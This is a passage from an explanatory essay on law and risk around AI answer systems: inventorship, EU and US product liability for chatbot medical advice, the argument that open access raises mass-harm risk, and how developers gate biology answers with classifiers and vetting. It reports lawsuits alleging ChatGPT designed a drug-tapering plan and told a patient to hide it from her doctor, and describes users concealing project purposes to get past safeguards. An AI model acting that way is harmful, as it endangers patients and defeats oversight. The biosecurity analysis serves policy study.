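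The patent office's earlier guidance, from February 2024, dealt with this more directly. Under it, a person who only presented a problem to an AI system might not be a proper inventor, and recognising the value of the system's output did not necessarily make someone an inventor. A carefully constructed prompt, however, could count as a significant contribution. The office withdrew that guidance entirely in November 2025. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions rest on the same court decisions, and that the new one mainly encourages examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

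Someone who only typed the question is probably not an inventor, but might still get a patent. The patent office presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors, so the problem might not be discovered until a competitor challenged the patent in court. Mara would have a better claim to be an inventor if she had worked out which part of the molecule to change. The laboratory's chemist might also have a claim if the original design had failed and they had found a way to fix it.

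If nobody qualifies as an inventor, nobody can hold a valid patent on the compound, and anyone may copy it. That could make the drug cheaper, but companies would have less reason to pay for clinical trials to test whether it works.

### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

Under the European Union's product liability rules, people injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly covers software, including AI systems used over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the directive to lead to more claims, partly because it also covers psychological harm.

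A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect when people use it in a reasonably foreseeable way. People foreseeably ask chatbots for medical advice, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice telling people not to ask would not be enough to protect a developer. A company also cannot exclude its liability in the terms of use. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, so the unpredictability on which Matthias based his argument is not in itself a defence.

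Mara would normally have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Few patients could do that for a large AI model. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, and the developer can try to prove the opposite. In most countries, the developer could also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this would be hard to argue because AI models are well known to give wrong answers.

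The developer's best defence is probably that Mara's injury came from information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The Court of Justice of the European Union drew this line under the old rules in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have printed "minutes". A reader who left it on her ankle for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the paper was only its medium. Mara could still try to sue on other grounds, such as carelessness.

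If a chatbot's answer is like a newspaper column, Mara has no claim against the developer under the directive. She could reply that an answer system's purpose is to produce answers, whereas a newspaper is the same object whatever advice it carries. The directive also describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", which fits a system that composes its advice as it runs. Mara's argument seems the better one, especially when the answer concerns a particular patient, but no court has tested it under the new rules.

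The format of the answer might also matter. Under the directive, products include digital manufacturing files, which let machines such as 3D printers produce an object automatically. If the answer system had sent a file straight to the laboratory's machines, that file could be a defective product, while the same instructions written for a chemist to read might only be information.

For now, Mara's rights would also depend on where she lived. EU countries have to write a directive into national law before one private party can rely on it against another. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and that twelve other countries had drafts. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Mara could probably use the new rules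 next week if she lived in Hungary, but not if she lived in Austria.

Older products stay under the old rules, which did not mention software. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules, and putting a major new model behind an existing chatbot might well count as one. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside any commercial activity. If Mara had run a volunteer project's model on her own computer, she might have had no developer to claim from.

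The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament split in October over whether to bring it back. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets rules for how companies build and supply their systems, and it does not give an injured person like Mara a claim for compensation. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that systems can also cause harm during testing. The product rules don't cover that harm if the company has not yet put the system on the market or into service.

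### Lawsuits in the United States

American courts have also considered whether bad advice is a product. In Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom reference book ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because product liability covers objects and not the ideas in a book. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. The court added that software might also count as a product if it fails to do what it was designed for.

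In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida drew a similar line in a suit about a teenager who died after using the companion chatbot Character.AI. She let product-liability claims proceed if they concerned the app's design, but not if they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court never reviewed her reasoning. Design and ideas are harder to separate in a system that answers questions, because a dangerous answer may be both an idea and evidence of bad design.

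The suit closest to Mara's case dates from late October 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. She was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle. *אל תספרי לרופא* (גואטה, 2026) reports that the parents also say the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue it when she had seizures. OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

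The parents accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. A Florida man makes the same accusation in a suit covered by CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He says ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. In another case, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment. No court has yet tested these allegations.

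California makes it a crime to diagnose or treat people without a licence. Lawmakers wrote such rules with human impostors in mind, and a medical textbook doesn't break them, because it gives every reader the same information. The epilepsy suit has a stronger basis for claiming unlicensed practice because the alleged schedule was for one patient. But that accusation may weaken a product-liability claim. American courts have generally judged doctors by whether they were careless, not by the strict standard for products. The more a chatbot's advice resembles a doctor's service, the easier it may be for the company to argue that it isn't a product.

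Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law therefore prevents the most direct use of the responsibility gap as a defence, but it doesn't make the developer automatically liable. Because the law also covers users, Mara couldn't defend herself by saying that the chatbot had acted on its own if Tom sued her for carelessness.

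Many of the other pending cases have little to do with medical or scientific answers. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October, many of whose claims resemble earlier ones against Meta. Three private suits filed the same week include claims of product liability and wrongful death, and one is over the death of a 15-year-old, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). These cases could still matter to someone like Mara if they lead a higher court to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

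### What the doctor's refusal changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts certain programs that support clinical decisions, and the FDA revised its guidance on that exemption in January 2026. To qualify, a program must advise health professionals and let them review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that advise patients directly don't qualify.

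The FDA's authority over Mara's answer system depends on what its maker intends it for. A program sold to diagnose her illness is a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot may not be if the company selling it says it is not for diagnosis or treatment, even if millions of people use it for that. The exemption is meant for software that reaches patients through a professional, but patients use general-purpose chatbots directly.

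The rules for the compound are much clearer. It is an unapproved new drug, and US law generally forbids companies to ship such drugs for treating people. The FDA can allow one seriously ill patient to receive an experimental drug, as Sijbrandij did, but a licensed doctor has to take responsibility for the treatment. Under the federal Right to Try Act, a patient does not need the FDA's permission but still needs a doctor, and the drug must already have passed an early trial in humans. The EU lets countries exempt medicines made for an individual patient if a health professional orders them and takes direct personal responsibility. Mara's doctor declined, so she could not use any of these routes unless she found another doctor.

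No general rule stops Mara from injecting herself. The law mostly regulates the people who supply treatments. In 2017, for example, the FDA warned that selling gene-therapy kits for people to use on themselves was illegal, but it did not threaten the buyers. If Mara worked alone, she would also avoid the ethics review that Paul Conyngham faced.

### Compensating Mara and Tom

Under these rules, the four parties had different duties, and each set of rules leaves something open.

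| Party | What it owed | What no rule clearly settles |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A system as safe as the public is entitled to expect | Whether a dangerous answer is a product or information |
| Laboratory | A safe product, and no unapproved drugs for treating people | How far it must investigate what a customer plans to do |
| Doctor | Honest advice about the risks, and continued ordinary care | Whether to monitor a patient who goes ahead alone |
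| Mara | Reasonable care not to injure Tom | Whether she needed anyone's approval to test an AI's answer on herself |

The doctor has the strongest position. Doctors don't have to supervise a treatment they consider unsafe, but refusing doesn't end their duties to an existing patient. Regular blood tests might have caught the damage to Mara's liver early, though some doctors would worry that ordering the tests made them part of the experiment. When the virologist Beata Halassy treated her own breast cancer with an unapproved therapy she had prepared herself, her oncologists agreed to monitor her so they could step in if something went wrong. Mara's doctor could have refused to supervise the injections and still offered to monitor her.

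The laboratory faces the greatest risk of liability. The EU directive treats it as the manufacturer because it supplied a finished product as part of its business. Following the customer's design exactly is no defence, because that exemption covers only makers of components. The label warned that the product was "for research use only", but Mara had told the laboratory by email that she would ignore the warning. If she hadn't told it, the laboratory could have argued that nobody should expect a research chemical to be safe to inject. It would have had a better defence in some US states, where a manufacturer that follows a buyer's specifications is liable only if the design is obviously dangerous.

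The compensation depends on whether Mara or Tom is hurt. Suppose the injury costs €200,000 and a court in Budapest finds the compound defective but considers Mara half responsible. If Mara is hurt, the court can reduce her compensation to €100,000. If Tom is hurt and was not careless himself, he can claim the full €200,000, because another person's carelessness doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. If the court holds both the developer and the laboratory liable, Tom can collect the whole amount from either, and the companies then have to settle their shares between themselves.

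Tom could also sue Mara for carelessness under ordinary national law, but not under the directive. The directive's definition of a manufacturer can include a person who has a product made. That describes Mara quite well, but she is exempt because she never supplied the compound commercially. Even if Tom won, Mara might not have €200,000 to pay him.

The victim could therefore win in court and still receive no compensation. Those found liable may be unable to pay, for example if a small laboratory goes bankrupt, and the developer, the only company that could pay, may persuade the court that its AI's answer was only information. EU countries may set up compensation funds for victims in this position, but the directive does not require them to.

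## The argument that open access raises the risk of mass harm

A court can order a company to compensate Tom for his reaction to a needle, but it can do little after an attack or accident that kills a million people, so people who worry about mass harm concentrate on preventing it. Many of them think such a catastrophe is more likely with open access to answer systems, meaning that anyone can ask anything without showing who they are or why they want to know. This idea predates ChatGPT by more than twenty years.

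### Joy, Bostrom and Amodei

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, compared the weapons of the twentieth century with the technologies he expected in the twenty-first. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programmes tended to need large facilities. Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would remove these obstacles, so that "knowledge alone" would be enough. He called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction, and it worried him all the more because an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, can copy itself.

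Joy was troubled by a passage about the future of machines, then discovered that Theodore Kaczynski had written it. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy wrote, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist."

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a more exact form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

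Bostrom's main example starts with Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have warned other physicists off the subject without telling them what to look for, and others would soon have had the same idea. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass. Bostrom expects that people would still have destroyed many cities, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

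Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

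A technology doesn't have to be very easy to use to meet this definition if a single use could do enough harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but a single success would be enough to meet the definition if the same team could spend that year making a biological agent that kills billions.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied the idea to AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, which rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to cause an epidemic probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. A "disturbed loner" may want to kill many people but lacks the skill. Amodei fears that an AI model could give the loner the specialist's ability without the specialist's reasons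 for restraint. His company sells the technology he is warning about, which could bias him in either direction.

### The argument step by step

Together, the three authors' claims make the following argument:

1. A few people want to cause mass harm.
2. Most of them lack the ability.
3. Training has kept this ability and such motives mostly apart.
4. Answer systems supply the ability to people without the training.
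5. Defences do not improve as fast.
6. Therefore open access to answer systems raises the risk of mass harm.

The conclusion is only that open access raises the risk of mass harm, not by how much. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still think that the added risk is tiny or that the benefits of access outweigh it.

### Who wants mass harm

Bostrom points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. He also argues that people differ so much in character and circumstances that some small fraction will choose almost any given act, however self-defeating.

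Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is that someone who wants to kill many people may not spend months working towards it. Most lone attackers are disturbed and may lack the patience. A biological attack could also infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't fit the military fantasies that many violent people have.

Amodei replies that some ideological groups are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and that motives can change. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, mass shootings became more common from the 1990s, and no new technology explains the shift. He concludes that murderers copy each other. If so, the apparent lack of interest in biological attacks is a poor guide to the future, because one widely reported attack could inspire others.

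### Why capable groups have failed

Aum Shinrikyo failed to produce the biological weapons it wanted, although one member had trained in virology at Kyoto University. This supports the claim that even determined people usually lack the ability to make such weapons. The group did make a nerve gas, which killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

The case of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult Bostrom cites, also shows that the ability to cause mass harm depends on more than information. A 2011 study by Richard Danzig and colleagues found that the cult's strict hierarchy helped it start and fund weapons programmes but distorted how it developed and assessed them. A chatbot can't correct that distortion by making followers report failed experiments to their leader.

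This organisational explanation is less reassuring if an answer system lets one person do the work of several. Someone working alone has no leader to please and no colleagues who might go to the police. But they also have less money and less help, and nobody knows whether these disadvantages would outweigh the advantages of working alone.

### Training, insiders and states

The argument's weakest evidence is for the claim that the need for training keeps people with murderous motives from gaining the ability to cause mass harm. This claim rests mostly on plausible assumptions about scientists' character, and there are exceptions. Amodei himself mentions Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Many terrorists are also relatively well educated.

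Amodei replies that when an attack is difficult, the successful attackers will be skilled people, even if skilled people rarely want to attack. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people attempt a difficult attack, and only 100 of them have training. If 10% of the trained people and 0.1% of the others succeed, there will be 10 successful attackers with training and about one without. More than 90% of the successful attackers will therefore have training.

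The argument does not depend on this premise. Even if training were unrelated to motive, giving the ability to more people would increase the number who have both the ability and a motive to misuse it. The increase would be larger if untrained people were more likely than trained people to have that motive.

States and trained insiders may still be the greater danger. They already have laboratories, materials and much of the knowledge, and an AI model could help them cause worse harm than they could before. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis arguing that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter. A government could also build or acquire its own AI model, so closing a public chatbot would hardly affect it. If states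 pose most of the danger, restricting public access would reduce the total risk only slightly, though it could still reduce the risk from individuals.

### What answer systems supply

Amodei says that in 2023 sceptics objected to this step on the grounds that everything a chatbot knew was already on Google. He replies that Google searches never provided certain key steps or much of the practical know-how. Sceptics then said that models offered only theory. But according to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas.

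The Active Site trial of models from that period was too small to confirm or rule out a doubling, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better advice. Other analysts have also become more worried. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a RAND analysis in which Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey concluded in December 2025 that current models increase the risk of biological weapons.

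Amodei is less concerned about any single fact than about help that continues for weeks or months, like technical support for a customer who doesn't understand computers. This makes the premise harder to test, because a model that answers an exam question correctly may still lose track of a long project or fail to notice that its user has misunderstood an instruction.

### Attack and defence

If defenders got as much help from AI as attackers did, open access might not increase the danger. Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage in biology because a disease spreads by itself, while vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly on a huge scale.

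Earlier detection can allow people to respond to an outbreak while it is much smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that cases double every four days. If the response starts after 28 days, cases will have doubled seven times and multiplied by 128. If better detection brings the response forward to day 12, they will have multiplied by only 8. AI may be able to help people detect outbreaks sooner. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina describes AI as changing how people develop systems for monitoring disease.

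AI can speed up vaccine design much more than the other parts of a response. The Australian laboratory that made a vaccine for one dog, Rosie, needed less than two months, but a vaccine for millions of people also needs trials, factories and a public willing to take it.

Some defences are useful whatever the disease. Amodei suggests better protective equipment and research on cleaning indoor air, including with a type of ultraviolet light. He also mentions a scheme in which governments promise in advance to buy emergency equipment at a fixed price, so that suppliers can afford to stockpile it. These measures would also help in a natural epidemic, so even someone who rejects the argument about AI has reason to consider them.

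A defence helps only if people use it. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of made-to-order genetic material filled a test order that should have raised concern. US federal law did not require the suppliers to screen orders. The study supports the claim that defences lag behind, but the delay in this case has political causes, and a law could shorten it.

In computer security, defenders have a better chance of keeping up, because they can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before anyone attacks. Some AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, and Amodei expects them to become a serious threat, but he thinks they are much less likely to kill people on the scale of a biological attack.

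In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computers. Joy wrote more than 26 years ago that the world was already "on the cusp" of the danger, and nothing on the scale he feared has happened since. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when the danger will arrive, but weaker evidence that it never will, because a series of small attacks may be a poor guide to the chance of a rare and enormous one.

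### A simple product

Three numbers show how access could affect the risk:

*A* = *N* × *m* × *s*

*N* people have access to an answer system, and a share *m* of them seriously attempt mass harm in a given year. The system adds *s* to the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *A* is the expected number of additional successful attacks a year. The figures in the table are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk.

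| Situation | *N* | *m* | *s* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists only | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |
| Everyone, with a weak system | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Everyone, with a strong system | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Everyone, with a strong system and defences that stop 99% of these attacks | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |

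Opening a system to the public raises *N*. It needn't change *m*, but if specialist training filters out murderous people, *m* will be higher among the public than among specialists. Better models raise *s*, while safeguards and defences lower it.

A small probability matters when many people have access. In the second row, each attempt's chance of success rises by only 1 in 10,000, but there are 100 attempts a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one additional attack is about 10%. With 100,000 users and the same *m*, there would be one attempt every hundred years. Bostrom similarly argues that if only one in a million people able to start a nuclear war would do so, it would not be very alarming for a handful of people to have that power.

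Under this formula, a sceptic needs to establish that answer systems add nothing to the chance of success, so that *s* is zero and the number of users makes no difference. If *s* is very small but not zero, the number of users still matters. This is why researchers argue so much about uplift.

The product of the three numbers is not a useful estimate of the actual risk. If each number could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. The table also treats attempts as independent, although one new way around a safeguard could help many people in the same week.

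### Harm without malice

A person can also cause mass harm while trying to do good. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which each of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone, and each has to estimate whether it would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful, it will still be taken if just one of them judges it too favourably.

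One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of land.

If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of misjudging a harmful step, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

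*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each person independently has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to take the step, the chance that at least one of ten people takes it is about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). For 1,000 people, it is over 99.9%. This can happen even if nobody is careless or selfish, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic.

Answer systems could make the problem worse by increasing both the number of people who can take steps once limited to a few laboratories and the probability *p* that each person misjudges the danger. Non-experts are more likely to misjudge it, especially after a long conversation with a chatbot that agrees with them. But a system that identifies the danger and explains it clearly could reduce *p* for all its users.

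The formula no longer holds if people's judgements are correlated, as they will be if everyone consults the same model. In the extreme case, either all the users make the same mistake or none do. The chance that someone takes the harmful step is then 1%, however many users there are, but in that 1% of cases every user is ready to take it.

An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose 10% of harmful steps look safe, and each person has a 10% chance of misjudging each of these but never misjudges the others. The average error rate is still 1%.

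| People able to act | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0% | 1% |

Shared errors make it less likely that anyone takes a particular harmful step, but when a mistake does occur, more people make it. Among 1,000 people with independent errors, about ten will misjudge any given step. With partly shared errors, usually nobody misjudges a step, but about 100 people misjudge each deceptive step. Shared errors therefore reduce the risk when a single person can do all the damage. If the damage grows with every person who acts, the total may be the same on average but arrive all at once, which can overwhelm hospitals or emergency services. However, a developer can correct a shared mistake for everyone by correcting the model.

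Experts can also share an error. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb produced 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom compares this with an earlier calculation, which correctly showed that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. He considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake in the yield calculation instead.

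Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in such situations be less willing to act alone. They can share their reasoning, hold a vote or follow an institution's rules. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they agreed on safety guidelines at a conference the following year. People who can't communicate can consider whether most others who could take the step would approve. Private users of an answer system will find even this difficult, because they don't know who else has received the same answer.

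One objection, summed up by the title of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that people who ignored the majority have brought about a good deal of progress. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes of those who act alone better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too much.

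Both sides could agree to judge an action partly by whether anyone can undo it. When Liam Price tried an open mathematical problem without asking the experts, a wrong answer would have wasted some of their time. But even the person who releases an organism that reproduces may be unable to get it back.

### Does discovery add to the danger?

Much of the argument would hold even if answer systems never discovered anything, because a malicious person who can't carry out a known method could benefit from a patient explanation of it. A newly discovered method could be more dangerous because, unlike with a known one, defenders wouldn't know what to prepare for.

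AI can quickly design potentially dangerous substances. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) describes how a drug-discovery program, set to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, generated computer designs for 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. But a non-expert would struggle to make and test them. In this respect, a new discovery is harder to misuse than established knowledge, which other people have already tested.

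For now, discovery therefore probably helps experts and states more than beginners. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, similarly describes AI as potentially enabling non-experts to create existing weapons and helping experts create more novel agents. Software is an exception, because a person with no training can run a new attack program on their own computer and see at once whether it works.

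The most dangerous discovery for a non-expert to receive would be an easier method of causing mass harm. Bostrom's story about Szilard is about this kind of discovery. An easier method would raise the chance of success for everyone who learned of it. It would also be hard to keep secret if it came from a public model, since others could ask the same question and, as with Price's problem, would probably get a similar answer. Defenders and developers would have a chance to prepare if they thought to ask the question too, and developers could do so before releasing the model.

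Amodei raises the more extreme possibility that an AI model far more capable than those of January 2026 could help people create a type of organism that nobody has yet made, sooner than they otherwise would. In 2024 a group of scientists warned that this organism might escape the natural processes that keep other life in check. They thought people might be able to create it within one to a few decades. The organism and its effects are both highly uncertain, so this possibility is a reason to watch what the most capable systems can discover, but it provides little evidence about the risk from ordinary users today.

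### How developers and governments rate the risk

According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, leading developers now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern in reports on their models. So do the risk-assessment teams at the British and American government AI institutes. However, public assessments by the organisations that build and test AI models rarely estimate the probability of mass harm.

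Anthropic has released its leading models under stricter protections since mid-2025, when its tests suggested that they might be approaching a dangerous level of ability. The protections include a separate program that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. This program accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. In January, Amodei wrote that models without safeguards were probably close to being useful throughout the process of making such a weapon to someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology. The risk from the protected versions should be lower, but the assessment is almost a year old and the models have improved since.

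OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated its new ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology. It described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. A rating like this determines which safeguards a company applies, but people sometimes mistake it for a forecast of an attack.

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned about biological weapons in his annual speech on threats on 13 October, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) shows that he discussed AI alongside hostile states and terrorism. The government's own test results are more mixed. The UK AI Security Institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled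 to complete a genetic design task from beginning to end, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

The survey of 272 experts classes dangerous AI capabilities, which include cyberattacks and manipulation as well as biology, as low-probability but high-impact risks. One anonymous participant thought that tests before release and other controls would reduce the danger but leave a substantial risk as models spread. However, MIT Technology Review Japan notes that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient.

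The ratings differ partly because nobody can observe the risk directly. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far developers' tests are from an estimate of real-world danger. A test can show that a model answers questions about biology, but estimating the danger also requires knowing how many people would try to misuse the answers and what would stop them. The Belfer Center's view can at least be tested against events, because its paper ends with nine specific predictions about how the first major attack of this kind might occur.

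## Who should be allowed to ask, and for what

A person who wants to act on a dangerous answer needs an AI system that will give it, usually needs materials and a laboratory, and sometimes needs a publisher or a doctor. Companies and governments can therefore restrict who uses a system, what it answers, what it learns in training, who can buy materials and laboratory services, and what people may publish or give to patients. Each restriction stops some dangerous people but also hinders some harmless ones.

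### One model under two names

Anthropic offers its most capable public model in two versions that start at the same price. Anyone with a paid subscription can use the version described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same underlying model with looser safeguards, available only to organisations the company has vetted.

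The safeguards rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for risky requests and answers. When someone asks Fable a biology question and a classifier flags it, the answer usually comes instead from Opus 5, an older and weaker model. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked in this way. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* describes the result as a flood of false positives. In August the company retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, test results and school-level biology now get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go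 to the weaker model, so a patient who asked Fable to design a new compound would probably not get its best answer.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some questions that are very likely harmless, because benign and dangerous research can look alike. Its example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked every question about venom would have blocked that research.

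The reverse mistake, helping with a dangerous project, is harder to prevent. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid the purpose of their work and sent requests through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with civilian and military ties. Each request could look legitimate even if the project was dangerous. A classifier that checks requests one at a time will tend to miss such a project, so Anthropic also has to look for patterns across conversations. This requires keeping records of what people ask, which reduces every user's privacy.

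Fable 5 also launched with a limit on helping people develop advanced language models. Unlike a fallback, this limit was at first invisible to users. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, then apologised and made it visible. A hidden restriction is especially bad for non-experts, who may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best one available.

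### Vetting the person

Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security work. The life sciences programme, which the company developed with the US government, relaxes the biology safeguards for professional research and leaves the others in place.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access. It admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a cybersecurity programme in which individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply on behalf of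 a whole team.

Vetting mainly stops anonymous users and people with no plausible reason to ask. Trained insiders pass easily. It also excludes harmless people who don't belong to an institution. Paul Conyngham, who worked on a vaccine for his dog with the help of chatbots, was an entrepreneur with no laboratory when he began. A programme open only to institutions would have excluded him until a university took him on.

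Nationality can matter as much as training for access. In June 2026 the US government blocked access to Mythos 5 over national security concerns, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that the government then let more than 100 companies and institutions use the model. For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* stated that only US organisations could have Mythos 5.1 for the time being. A cancer researcher in Sydney or Nairobi could not have qualified then, whatever their credentials, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to include foreign partners.

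### Taking knowledge out of the model

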